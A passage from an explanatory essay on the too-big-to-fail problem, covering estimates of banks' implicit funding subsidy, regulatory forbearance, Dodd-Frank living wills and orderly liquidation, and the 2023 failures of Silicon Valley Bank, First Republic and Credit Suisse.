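In their model, breaking large banks into smaller ones would achieve nothing, because the government would be compelled to rescue a hundred small banks with the same exposure just as it would one large bank. They recommend limits on short-term debt and, if regulation is costly, would apply them first to the institutions that the authorities would be most tempted to save. The model leaves out some other reasons for worrying about size, such as the difficulty of replacing a large bank's services, but it gives good reason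 to doubt that banning large banks would end rescues.

*Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, a later paper by Acharya and Yorulmazer, proposes a way to discourage herding. Instead of rescuing failed banks, the authorities could lend to surviving banks so that they can buy the failed ones. In the model, this does as much good in the crisis as a rescue and also rewards the banks that avoided the shared mistake, but it requires some banks to have avoided it.

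### How much the guarantee is worth

Nobody pays a fee for an implicit guarantee, so economists have to infer its value from other prices. *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990) is an event study of Conover's testimony in September 1984. It compares how bank share prices moved around the testimony with how they would normally have moved. It found that shares of banks thought too big to fail rose and shares of other banks fell, by amounts that depended on each bank's size and solvency.

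O'Hara and Shaw also found that investors had responded to the policy the Wall Street Journal described, which differed from the one Conover intended. An official can therefore create a guarantee by accident, and withdrawing it may be much harder.

Banks have also paid to become too big to fail. In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, Brewer and Jagtiani (2011) estimate that during the US merger boom of 1991 to 2004, banks paid at least $15 billion extra for mergers that took them past the sizes commonly regarded as too big to fail.

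Most other research looks at borrowing costs, which economists measure in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so an advantage of 60 basis points on $100 billion of debt is worth $600 million a year. As a simplification, suppose that lenders lose nothing in a rescue. Then

funding advantage = chance of distress × chance of rescue × share of the loan that lenders would otherwise lose.

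If a bank has a 1 percent chance of getting into distress in a year, the chance of a rescue is then 75 percent, and lenders would lose 40 percent of their money without one, the bank's funding advantage is 0.3 percent, or 30 basis points. In a crisis the chance of distress might rise to 4 percent, which would raise the advantage to 120 basis points even though lenders thought a rescue no more likely than before. A fall in the advantage may likewise mean that lenders no longer expect a rescue, or only that they think the bank won't need one.

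The simplest way to measure the advantage is to compare the interest rates on large and small banks' bonds. But large banks may borrow more cheaply for other reasons, such as economies of scale or weak competition. A guarantee may also lead a bank to take more risk, which raises its borrowing cost and partly hides the guarantee's effect.

*Quantifying Structural Subsidy Values for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (Ueda and Weder di Mauro, 2013) uses credit ratings to estimate how much expected support lowers banks' borrowing costs. The rating agency Fitch rated each bank overall, on its strength without outside help, and on its likelihood of receiving such help. Using data on 895 banks in 95 countries, the paper estimates how much expected support raised the overall rating, then counts each step on the rating scale as about 22 basis points of interest. It puts the reduction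 at about 60 basis points at the end of 2007 and about 80 at the end of 2009.

The 2007 estimate is uncertain. Banks looked stronger without government support in 2007 than in 2009, and Ueda and Weder di Mauro say that adjusting for this would cut the 2007 estimate to 20 basis points while leaving the 2009 estimate at 80. The method also assumes that Fitch judged governments correctly, though it has the strength that ratings don't fluctuate with the markets.

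Another method, contingent claims analysis, works because rescues usually protect lenders much better than shareholders. Economists use a bank's share price to estimate how likely it is to become insolvent, and from that calculate what it should cost to insure its debt against default. They then compare this with the market price of credit default swaps, which provide this insurance. If the market price is lower, investors presumably expect the government to cover some of the loss. This method avoids comparing large banks with small ones, but few people trade these swaps even in calm periods, and their prices may be unreliable in a severe crisis.

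The IMF (2014), in a chapter of its Global Financial Stability Report, tried all three methods and trusted the bond comparison least. Its estimates covered wide ranges:

| Region | Advantage in 2013, basis points | Value to the largest global banks, 2011–12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | At least 15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 25–60 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 20–60 | $20–110 billion |
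| Euro area | 60–90 | $90–300 billion |

The dollar figures are high estimates because they apply the advantage to all of the banks' liabilities, including deposits that governments openly insure.

Every method of measurement shows that big banks' funding advantage shrank after the financial crisis. The Roosevelt Institute's *Two Opposing Methods Tell Us the Too Big To Fail Subsidy Has Collapsed* points out that bond comparisons and option-style models have opposite weaknesses, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. The IMF was more cautious, finding that in advanced economies outside Europe the advantage had fallen from its peak but was still larger than before the crisis, and that investors everywhere still thought rescues likely.

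The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, ran 42 statistical models of bond costs in 2014. All of them showed that larger US banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, more than half showed the opposite. But when the office assumed that banks were as risky as they had been in the crisis, most of the models again showed larger banks borrowing more cheaply. The formula predicts this pattern if the guarantee survived and only became less valuable in calm conditions.

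The best evidence that creditors' beliefs changed comes from the economists Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu, who tried to hold the risk of insolvency constant. They found that after Lehman Brothers failed, the largest US banks paid considerably more to borrow than equally risky banks had paid before, which implies that creditors thought a rescue much less likely. The Financial Stability Board reviewed the reforms in 2021 and also thought they had reduced moral hazard, though governments had kept supporting some failing banks.

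The reforms probably made lenders less confident of a rescue but didn't convince them that none would come. The 2024 American Banker column *What will it actually take to let big banks fail?* doubted that markets or the public believed claims that too big to fail had ended.

### Forbearance and the 1991 rule

A government can also break its promises through forbearance, which means letting a failing bank stay open. This requires no immediate public spending, so it attracts much less attention than a bailout, but it can eventually cost more.

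Suppose the bank in the earlier example has lost all of its capital and now has £90 of assets and £90 of guaranteed debt. If the supervisor closes it today and sells the assets at full value, the government loses nothing. If the bank stays open, it can choose between the same two projects on a slightly smaller scale. The safe one would pay its shareholders £2.70. The risky one would pay them an average of £12.60 and lose the government an average of £18.90. The shareholders have nothing left to lose, so they take almost any bet that might save the bank, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

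American savings and loan associations took short-term deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed rates. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than they were earning on their old mortgages, and many became insolvent. By 1983, paying off the insured depositors of the insolvent associations would have cost about $25 billion, but the industry's insurance fund held only about $6 billion.

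Regulators delayed closing insolvent savings and loan associations. They lowered capital requirements and allowed accounting methods that hid losses, while Congress let the associations move into riskier lending. Many invested heavily in commercial property. Between 1986 and 1995 more than 1,000 failed, at a final cost of about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Falling property and oil prices raised the cost, but so did the delay, which gave insolvent associations years to add to their losses.

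Supervisors may put off closing a troubled bank for bad reasons, such as political pressure or fear of looking incompetent. Estimates from an earlier wave of US bank failures suggest that regulators were especially reluctant to close the largest and smallest troubled banks and gave too much weight to immediate costs. But delay can also be reasonable, because closure is hard to reverse and waiting can provide more information.

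In 1991 Congress tried to remove some of this discretion with a rule called prompt corrective action, part of the same law that restricted bank rescues. As a bank's capital falls, it faces tighter restrictions, including limits on growth and dividends. Once its capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to close the bank or take control of it, though they can get extensions. The rule is meant to make regulators act while the bank still has enough assets to repay all its creditors.

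Banks that fail usually turn out to have much less capital than they reported. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which uses confidential records of US bank examinations from 2000 to 2023, finds that a failed bank cost the FDIC an average of 23 cents for each dollar of its assets. If regulators had closed these banks when their real capital was 2 percent, the average loss should have been far smaller. Only about a quarter of the failed banks had been subject to prompt corrective action beforehand.

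Supervisors' ratings accurately predicted most failures within a year, and more than 80 percent of failing banks had already faced some kind of public enforcement action. But the rule depends on a bank's reported capital, which stays too high until somebody, often the supervisor, makes the bank admit its losses. Corrections that followed examinations accounted for up to half of the fall in a bank's capital in the five years before it failed. Supervisors therefore still have discretion under the rule, because they can delay action by being less demanding about what the bank's loans are worth.

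Correia and colleagues also measured the effect of this leniency in the 2008 crisis. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining some banks, and the federal ones are generally stricter. Which supervisor a bank had early in the crisis was close to random, and it affected how strictly the bank was treated for years afterwards. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, in a sample where 3.4 percent failed. Lenient supervisors therefore left open some banks that stricter ones would have closed. Banks that failed under strict supervision closed about a year sooner, and the FDIC's losses on them were around 9 percent lower relative to their assets.

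The stricter supervisors also caused banks to lend less, even to businesses that rarely defaulted, which is why Correia and colleagues think some temporary forbearance can be right in a crisis. *When Time is Not on Our Side* (Cole and White, 2017) puts more weight on the costs of delay. The comparison also leaves out banks with national charters, which include most of the largest banks, so it is weak evidence of how strict supervisors would be with a bank whose closure they feared.

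Separate evidence suggests that the 1991 law didn't end forbearance in bad times. In *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, Kasa and Spiegel (2008) studied more than 12,000 US banks from 1992 to 1997 and found that a weak bank was more likely to stay open if other banks in the same state were weak too.

Kasa and Spiegel think that closing the banks that do much worse than average may be good policy. If every bank is struggling, a weak one has probably been unlucky, but if it is struggling alone, its managers are probably at fault. Closing banks on this basis can therefore encourage good management at a lower cost to taxpayers. But their model doesn't let banks choose to take the same risks as each other, which is the danger that worries Acharya and Yorulmazer. Kasa and Spiegel reply that competing banks would find such coordination hard to sustain. Many large banks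 bet on the same kinds of mortgage in the run-up to 2008, which suggests that Kasa and Spiegel were too optimistic.

### What might make a promise credible

Stern thought a law forbidding bailouts was one of the least credible remedies. A ban doesn't make a bank's failure any less frightening, and officials can get around it by asking for emergency legislation, lending through the central bank, or closing the bank in a way that repays everyone. The same objection applies to the pledge that Schiff wants Congress to make about AI companies.

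Congress can also make rescues awkward without banning them, as it did in 1991 by requiring formal votes. Stern accepted that the 1991 law was reducing protection for creditors of smaller banks. But he thought the new procedure was much like what officials had done informally for Continental Illinois, and he doubted that a few recorded votes would stop a rescue in a crisis.

Mishkin (2005), in *How Big a Problem is Too Big to Fail?*, replied that Stern and Feldman exaggerated the problem and gave the 1991 law too little credit. The events of 2008 confirmed Stern and Feldman's view of very large firms. They were weaker evidence about the law because Bear Stearns and AIG were not insured banks, but officials also used the law's own exception to protect whole classes of bank creditors.

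Another possibility is to appoint officials who dislike bailouts. Stern and Feldman point out that central banks convinced the public that they would keep inflation low, which few people once thought possible. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a central bank can demonstrate its commitment every month, while a government may face the failure of a very large firm only once in a generation. Macey and Holdcroft, in *Failure Is an Option*, argue that politicians facing panicking markets and anxious voters will always rescue a firm they consider too big to fail. Lehman is a counterexample, but few politicians would want to repeat it.

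*Let the Worst One Fail* accepts that a government will put money into the banking system in a crisis, and proposes supporting the banks that have performed best and closing the worst or merging them into others. Every bank then has a reason to avoid being last, and the government doesn't have to make a promise it would later want to break. But officials must be able to rank the banks in the middle of a crisis, and be willing to close the worst one even if it is also the largest.

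Stern and Feldman preferred to make failures less damaging. They wanted supervisors to rehearse the failure of a large bank, lawmakers to settle in advance how its creditors would be treated, and regulators to limit what banks owe each other through the payment system. They also suggested making uninsured creditors bear a fixed share of any loss, large enough to make them watch the bank but too small to bankrupt them.

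These measures reduce the damage that closing a bank would do, which a ban on bailouts does not. In the invented case at the start, the government chose a £20 billion rescue because closure would have done £50 billion of damage. If preparation could cut that damage to £15 billion, the government would prefer to close the bank, and lenders would have reason to expect this even without a promise.

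## How resolution regimes and living wills are meant to work

After 2008, lawmakers in the United States and Europe tried to make the failure of a large bank less damaging, much as Stern and Feldman had recommended. They relied mainly on resolution, a legal process in which an authority takes over a failing bank, imposes losses on its owners and creditors, and keeps its vital services running. The main US law is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Title I requires large banks to plan for their own failure, and Title II lets the FDIC take over a failing financial company if ordinary bankruptcy would be too dangerous.

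### Why ordinary bankruptcy suits banks badly

When a US company can't pay its debts, it usually goes to a bankruptcy court. An automatic stay then stops most creditors from seizing its assets or canceling its contracts while it sells everything it owns or negotiates a plan to repay part of its debts. This can take years. An airline can keep flying in the meantime, but a bank's debts include its customers' deposits, so freezing its debts freezes the money people need for wages and rent.

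*Too Scared to Use* (Zhang 2026) gives two reasons why the United States treats banks differently. In the half-century before the FDIC existed, winding up a bank took about six years, and depositors got only part of their money back. Depositors who knew this had good reason to run at the first sign of trouble. A failed bank also stopped lending at once, so local businesses lost a lender that knew their reputations and circumstances.

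The FDIC handles failed banks itself, often closing a bank on a Friday and having it running again by Monday. But before 2010 its powers covered only insured banks, according to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024). It could not take over a bank's parent company, or a firm such as Lehman or AIG.

Lehman's bankruptcy also exposed a gap in the automatic stay. The firm had more than 900,000 derivatives positions, and US law let the firms on the other side cancel them despite the bankruptcy. According to Suska (2017), in *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime*, most of these firms rushed to cancel, but most of the contracts had no published prices, so the parties argued over who owed whom. In one dispute, Lehman claimed $484 million from a firm that claimed $217 million from Lehman. Some firms could not recover their collateral because it was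 missing or in frozen accounts.

### Living wills

A living will is a plan that a large bank must write to show how it could be wound down without a public rescue. In the United States the requirement generally applies to banks with at least $250 billion of assets, and to some smaller ones with riskier business. The eight US banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system file every two years, and the others every three.

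A bank first has to identify its critical functions, which the US rules call "critical operations", and its core business lines, meaning those whose failure would badly hurt its own profits or value. The two lists can differ. Clearing payments for smaller banks may earn little but be critical, while a lucrative business managing rich people's money may matter little outside the bank.

The bank must then trace what each of these activities depends on. A large bank is a group of companies under one parent that often share staff and systems. Suppose the deposit-taking company runs a payments service, but a second company in the group employs the programmers, a third owns the data center, and an outside supplier provides the software. If any of these stops operating, payments may stop too, even though the payments business is sound. The plan therefore has to cover every "material entity", meaning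 any group company that matters to a critical function or a core business line. The bank must also work out how much cash and capital these companies would need, and which businesses it could sell.

A Title I plan has to work under the ordinary insolvency rules, which for a parent company means the Bankruptcy Code, and the bank may not assume extraordinary government support. The eight largest banks all plan for only the parent company to go bankrupt while the deposit-taking bank stays open. This weakens Zhang's objection that the requirement is perverse because the United States stopped putting banks through bankruptcy long ago. But the parent would have to file while the group still had enough cash to get through bankruptcy. Banks therefore set triggers, such as a certain level of capital or cash, at which directors must consider filing. Directors who still hope to save the bank may find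 filing as hard as supervisors find closing a bank.

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans. If they jointly find a plan "not credible", the bank has to correct it. If it doesn't, the agencies can require it to hold more capital or cash, or restrict its growth and activities. After another two years, they can order it to sell parts of its business. The act does not define "credible", and Suska argues that the agencies should.

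In 2014 the FDIC rejected the living wills of 11 banks, partly because they relied on unrealistic assumptions about how customers and other firms would behave. The Fed did not also reject them, so the banks could not be penalized. In April 2016 both agencies rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks, and one agency or the other rejected two more. The agencies criticized JPMorgan Chase for estimating its cash needs only seven days ahead and for ignoring the possibility that foreign governments would freeze its subsidiaries' money. When Wells Fargo's revised plan also fell short that December, they barred the bank from setting up new international units or buying companies other than banks.

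### Orderly liquidation

Title II is the backup when bankruptcy would seriously harm the financial system. Although its official name is the Orderly Liquidation Authority, the FDIC can use it to keep most of a company open.

The FDIC normally needs the approval of its own board, the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury secretary before it can step in, much as it does for the systemic risk exception of 1991. If the firm is mainly a securities broker or an insurer, another agency or official takes the place of the FDIC's board. The Treasury secretary must find, among other things, that the firm is in or near default, that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private solution is available. If the firm's directors object, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision. The court may consider only whether the secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that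 the firm is a financial company and in or near default.

The FDIC then becomes the receiver and takes over the powers of the company's shareholders, directors and managers. It would prefer to do this late on a Friday, after US markets close. Over the weekend it would set up a bridge company, which temporarily takes over the failed firm's business. It would appoint a new board and chief executive, dismiss the managers responsible for the failure, and keep most of the other staff. The bridge company can last two years, and the FDIC can extend that by up to three more. During that time its managers sell, close or repair parts of the business under the FDIC's supervision.

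### Single point of entry

For a large US bank, the FDIC expects to put only the parent company into resolution, a strategy called single point of entry. It relies on shareholders and bondholders having claims on the parent, while depositors and most other customers deal with the operating bank below it.

Suppose an operating bank has assets of 1,000 and owes 900 to depositors and other outside creditors. Its parent company raised the remaining 100 by issuing shares for 40 and bonds for 60. The parent put 40 into the bank as share capital and lent it the other 60. The bank then loses 70 on bad loans.

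| Operating bank | Before the loss | After the loss | After resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | 1,000 | 930 | 930 |
| Debts to depositors and other outsiders | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Debt to the parent | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Capital | 40 | −30 | 30 |

After the loss, the operating bank is insolvent by 30. The FDIC takes control of the parent and moves the parent's assets, which are its shares in the bank and its loan to the bank, into a bridge company. The bridge company cancels the loan. The bank now has 930 of assets and 900 of debts, so it has 30 of capital again.

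The parent's own shares and bonds stay behind in the receivership. The old shareholders get nothing and lose 40. The bondholders were owed 60, and in exchange for their claims they get all the shares in the company that succeeds the bridge company. Those shares are worth 30, so the bondholders lose 30 and the other 30 has become new equity. Together the two groups have absorbed the whole loss:

40 + 30 = 70.

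A bail-in writes down a failing bank's debt or turns it into shares, so that creditors pay for the rescue instead of taxpayers. The operating bank stays open, and its depositors can use their accounts throughout. Exchanging bonds for shares would probably take at least nine months, because it requires audited accounts and independent valuations. The FDIC still expects to use this exchange, because it doubts that the stock market or a rival bank could quickly buy a controlling stake in such a large company.

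If the bank had lost 110 instead, the parent's 100 of shares and bonds would not have covered the loss. The FDIC might then have to put the operating bank into a separate proceeding, which the strategy is meant to avoid. Even in the original example, the repaired bank has capital of only about 3 percent of its assets, which might not reassure depositors. Wilmarth, in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise*, objects on these grounds that the parent's shareholders and bondholders will not provide enough resources, so a bailout remains possible. Whether Wilmarth is right about a particular bank depends on how much it loses and how much debt its parent has issued.

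### Loss-absorbing debt

A Federal Reserve rule that took effect in 2017 requires the largest US banks to have a minimum amount of total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which includes long-term, unsecured bonds issued by the parent company. The bonds have to be long-term so that their holders can't demand immediate repayment when the bank gets into trouble.

The rule also bars the parent from borrowing short-term from outsiders and from entering into most kinds of derivative with them. Its creditors are therefore mostly investors whose bonds came with a warning about losses in resolution. Other rules limit how much of this debt one large bank may hold in another, because a bail-in at the issuer could otherwise damage the holder.

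A bank must also decide where in the group to keep the money. If it places it all in subsidiaries beforehand, some may be in the wrong subsidiary when a loss occurs. If it keeps everything at the parent, foreign regulators may doubt that their local subsidiary will get any, and may seize that subsidiary's assets to protect local creditors. Banks therefore place some in their subsidiaries and hold the rest in reserve.

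Single point of entry gives the parent's bondholders a strong reason to watch the bank, but it gives the operating bank's lenders much less reason to be careful. In the example, everyone owed part of the 900 was repaid in full, including any depositors above the insurance limit. The strategy therefore reduces moral hazard less than closing the bank would, but it carries a lower risk of a run.

### The emergency fund

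A bank with enough capital can still run out of cash. The FDIC can therefore borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund and either lend the money to the bridge company or guarantee the company's borrowing.

At first the FDIC can borrow up to 10 percent of the failed company's total assets, as shown in its latest accounts. In the example, that would be

10% × 1,000 = 100.

To borrow more, or to borrow for longer than 30 days, it must agree on a repayment schedule with the Treasury. The limit then becomes 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. If all of the bank's remaining assets counted, the FDIC could borrow up to

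90% × 930 = 837.

The fund is for shortages of cash, and the FDIC may not use it to cover losses. Its loans carry extra interest to encourage early repayment. The FDIC expects to repay them from the failed company's assets or from new private borrowing, and the government's claims come before those of other creditors. If that isn't enough, the FDIC must charge other large financial companies the difference.

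The government therefore puts public credit at risk temporarily, as it does in a bailout. The main differences are that the parent's shareholders and bondholders take losses and the financial industry covers any that remain.

### Contracts, suppliers and staff

Capital and cash would not keep a bank open if other firms canceled their contracts with it. Title II therefore imposes a one-business-day stay on derivatives, repos and similar contracts, during which the other party may not cancel because of the failure. This gives the FDIC time to move the contracts, or the parent's guarantees of them, to the bridge company. If it does, the other party loses the right to cancel on those grounds.

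The stay did not apply in ordinary bankruptcy, and a foreign court might not enforce it for contracts under foreign law. In 2017 US regulators largely closed these gaps by requiring the largest banks to write similar stays into their contracts.

Operational continuity means that the staff, suppliers and systems behind a bank's services keep working during resolution. The authorities cannot improvise these arrangements over a weekend. The largest banks have rewritten important supply contracts so that suppliers cannot end them just because the bank has entered resolution. Some of these contracts can also pass to whoever buys part of the business. Regulators have recommended that the companies providing critical services within a group hold enough resources to operate for six months without the parent's help.

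Banks also have to identify employees who would be hard to replace and plan how to retain them. They must plan how to keep access to payment and clearing systems, whose operators may ask a troubled bank for more collateral. New directors may need approval from regulators in several countries.

### Resolution outside the United States

In 2011 the Financial Stability Board published its *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*, the international standard for resolution laws. Under the standard, each country should have an authority that can replace managers, move a bank's business to a bridge company, bail in creditors and briefly stop counterparties from cancelling contracts. Large banks should have resolution plans. The standard also entitles creditors to compensation if they do worse in resolution than they would have in an ordinary liquidation.

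In Britain, the Bank of England has these powers under the Banking Act 2009 and later amendments. The European Union adopted similar rules in a 2014 directive, and the Single Resolution Board deals with the largest banks in the euro area. Both Britain and the EU require banks to hold a minimum amount of debt and capital that can absorb losses. Under the EU rules, shareholders and creditors must usually bear losses equal to at least 8 percent of a bank's total liabilities and capital before a resolution fund financed by the industry can help cover the rest.

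Some foreign authorities plan to convert debt into shares in the existing company, whereas the FDIC would move the company's business to a bridge company. Some international banks have foreign subsidiaries that raise their own money and run their own affairs. Regulators may prefer to resolve the parts of such a bank separately, a strategy called multiple point of entry.

### Whether an unused living will is worth having

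No authority has yet used Title II on one of the largest US banks. When the FDIC published its overview in 2024, its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, admitted that until such a resolution succeeds, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

Suska thinks it implausible that regulators could simply follow a living will as written in a crisis, but defends the requirement mainly for the information it gives them. Kimberly Summe, a former Lehman executive, objected that regulators already had plenty of data about Lehman and failed to act on it. Suska replies that they may still have lacked usable data, or not known what else to ask for. The New York Fed's reluctance to ask for Lehman's derivatives contracts supports this reply, since a scheduled filing required of every large bank is unlikely to alarm the market the way a special request might.

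Suska suggests that regulators could also use the data to tailor rules to individual banks, for example by limiting a bank's overnight borrowing when its assets lose value. The public could compare an approved plan with what officials actually did. This would work poorly now because most of each plan is secret, so Suska proposes that officials explain any departure from a plan, or that the whole plan become public within a year of the bank's failure.

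The last benefit is more speculative. Suska thinks that writing a living will may counter overconfidence among a bank's executives, as a "premortem" is meant to do. In this exercise, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein recommend, people imagine that their project has ended in disaster and write a short history of how it happened. There is better evidence that planning has changed how banks organize themselves. The FDIC reports that they have reduced the number of companies in their groups and simplified who owns what.

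Zhang regards living wills as "a costly but unused formality". Government auditors found that in the early years banks spent between 55,000 and about 1 million hours a year on their plans, at a cost of between $500,000 and $105 million each. Zhang also doubts the work does much to discourage complexity, because by the tenth filing a bank is mostly editing an old document. These two complaints are hard to reconcile, since a plan that takes little effort to update is no longer very costly. The economist Simon Johnson called the requirement a "sham, meaningless boilerplate, and box checking".

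The FDIC has said that it does not intend to verify every capability and projection in the separate plans it requires from insured banks, according to Law360's *Key Aspects Of FDIC's Resolution Planning FAQ*.

It is also unclear whether living wills have changed what lenders expect. Suska cites a 2015 study by Viral Acharya and colleagues, which found that the Dodd-Frank Act had almost no effect on investors' expectations of a rescue. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu did find a change, but it dates from Lehman's failure, which may have influenced lenders more than the law did.

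Zhang's more serious criticism is that the whole resolution regime deals with one firm at a time, so it may contain the failure of a single badly run bank but can't calm a panic about all of them. Early in a crisis, officials often can't tell which they are facing, and they are unlikely to try an untested procedure when a rescue has worked before. Zhang argues that this is what happened in 2023. Zhang would extend the regime to much smaller firms, perhaps those with $25 billion of assets, so that officials could practice on failures that matter but would not threaten the whole economy.

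Resolution is meant to keep a bank's services running while its owners and the parent company's creditors lose money. Continental Illinois kept its services running but its creditors lost nothing, while Lehman's creditors lost money and much of its business stopped. Practicing a resolution would test whether the FDIC can separate a bank's services from its investors' claims.

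## What happened when large banks failed in 2023

Between March and May 2023, three US banks failed and Switzerland arranged an emergency takeover of Credit Suisse, one of the world's most systemically important banks. These events were the first large test of the resolution laws that governments passed after 2008. US regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, but protected large depositors at the first two by setting aside the normal rules. Swiss regulators had a resolution ready for Credit Suisse but chose the takeover instead.

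### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the investors who funded them. It had grown very quickly, to $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, and more than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when the Fed raised rates in 2022.

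Suppose a bank pays $100 for a bond that will pay $1.50 a year for ten years and then return the $100. If new bonds then pay 4 percent a year, a buyer will offer only about $80 for the old one. The bank can still collect its $100 by waiting, so accounting rules let it ignore the loss on bonds it intends to keep. Silicon Valley Bank held over 40 percent of its assets in such bonds. If enough depositors withdrew their money, it would have to sell the bonds and record the loss.

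On Wednesday, March 8, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Its share price fell 60 percent the next day. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday and were about to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. By comparison, Continental Illinois had taken ten days to lose about 30 percent of its funding. SVB's depositors were a concentrated group who followed the same news on social media and could move money from their phones. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday and handed it to the FDIC.

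SVB had filed a resolution plan with the FDIC in 2022 that proposed selling the bank whole or in pieces. Zhang calls this a living will and argues that regulators abandoned their planned procedures, which is a little unfair to them. The plan was SVB's first, and was the simpler kind that the FDIC requires from insured banks. SVB's parent company was too small to need a living will under Title I. The FDIC could have used Title II only on the parent, because Title II doesn't cover insured banks. The parent had not issued nearly enough long-term debt to absorb the bank's losses.

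The FDIC used its ordinary powers. It took over Silicon Valley Bank, moved the business to a bridge bank and sold much of it to First-Citizens, a North Carolina bank, about two weeks later. It did not rescue the parent company's shareholders or bondholders. The FDIC departed from normal practice only in how it treated uninsured depositors.

### The systemic risk exception

On Friday the FDIC said that SVB's uninsured depositors would get part of their money the following week and a certificate for the rest, which would pay out as the FDIC sold the bank's assets. This was consistent with the 1991 law, which normally requires the cheapest way of resolving a failed bank. By Sunday evening the government had instead promised to repay every depositor in full, both at SVB and at Signature, a New York bank with about $110 billion of assets that state regulators had closed that day.

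To do this, officials invoked the law's systemic risk exception, which requires them to conclude that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that another course would avoid or reduce the harm. The bank's size isn't part of the test, and nobody needs to have classed it as systemic beforehand.

SVB was only the eighteenth-largest US bank group and had few important connections to the rest of the financial system. But officials worried that if its depositors lost money, depositors elsewhere would withdraw theirs. Customers of similar banks would have had good reason to move their money to JPMorgan, because higher interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds and many other banks also relied on uninsured deposits. The FSB concludes that these similarities mattered more than the size of the failed banks.

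SVB was still an extreme case. Zhang finds that it had by far the worst combination of uninsured deposits and bond holdings among the mid-sized banks compared. But runs had already started at some of the others, and officials had a weekend to judge whether those runs would continue. Wealthy investors, including David Sacks and Bill Ackman, also put pressure on officials by publicly demanding a rescue.

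The same evening, the Fed announced an emergency lending scheme called the Bank Term Funding Program. It offered any eligible bank a one-year loan against its bonds, valuing them at face value instead of market price. A bank could therefore borrow $100 against the $80 bond in the example and repay its depositors without selling the bond at a loss. This was more generous than Bagehot's rule of lending against good collateral, since the collateral was worth less than the loan. Because the government announced the scheme and the promise to depositors together, it is impossible to know whether the scheme would have been enough by itself.

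Zhang reports that SVB's failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion, compared with usual annual losses of $1 billion or less. The FDIC attributed roughly $18 billion of this to protecting uninsured depositors. Banks must by law repay such costs through a special charge, so taxpayers did not pay directly.

### First Republic

First Republic, a San Francisco bank with about $230 billion of assets, lent to rich customers at low fixed rates and relied on uninsured deposits. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there in mid-March to show confidence in it. In late April, First Republic disclosed that customers had withdrawn about $100 billion in the first quarter. The Fed's new lending scheme gave the bank little help because most of its assets were mortgages that did not qualify as collateral.

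The FDIC took over First Republic on May 1 and immediately sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase, which cost the insurance fund an estimated $13 billion. The sale did not protect shareholders or bondholders. JPMorgan took on all the deposits, including the uninsured ones, and its bid was the cheapest option, so officials did not need the systemic risk exception.

This was close to how the system should work, except that the country's largest bank became larger. The FSB warns that repeated takeovers like this could worsen the too-big-to-fail problem. It also found that regulators had too little information about how to wind up the three US banks, and that having long-term debt that could absorb losses would have helped.

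### Why Switzerland didn't use its plan

Credit Suisse had suffered years of scandals and losses. In October 2022, rumors on social media that it was insolvent helped set off withdrawals of up to 12–15 billion Swiss francs a day. It survived because it had about 230 billion francs of cash and easily sold assets. A second run began on March 15, 2023, days after SVB failed, when a large shareholder said it would not invest more. That evening, Switzerland's central bank and its financial regulator, FINMA, declared that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By that Sunday, FINMA judged that the bank could not survive because it was running out of cash.

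The authorities had been preparing since the previous summer. FINMA had valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order for a single point of entry resolution, and shared the documents with foreign regulators, who said they were ready to support the plan. The bank could have reopened on Monday with new managers and core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, an extraordinarily high level for a large bank.

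Instead, the government arranged for UBS, the other giant Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse. It used an emergency decree to stop shareholders of either bank from voting on the deal. It also agreed that UBS would bear the first CHF 5 billion of losses on certain assets and the government would cover up to CHF 9 billion after that.

| | UBS takeover | Prepared resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit Suisse shareholders | CHF 3 billion of UBS shares | Nothing |
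| Holders of AT1 bonds | Nothing | Nothing |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | No loss | Shares in the repaired bank |
| New public lending facilities | Up to CHF 200 billion | Up to CHF 100 billion |
| Public guarantee against losses on assets | CHF 9 billion | None planned |

Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds are a kind of bank debt that can lose all its value if the bank gets into serious trouble.

Swiss officials gave several reasons for preferring the takeover to a bail-in, which would have converted more than CHF 50 billion of Credit Suisse's debt into shares. They feared that a bail-in a week after the US failures would frighten investors in other banks, and they doubted that customers would trust a recapitalized Credit Suisse on its own. The second reason seems stronger. Customers were leaving even though Credit Suisse met its capital requirements, so more capital might not have stopped them,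 whereas UBS could offer them a bank they trusted.

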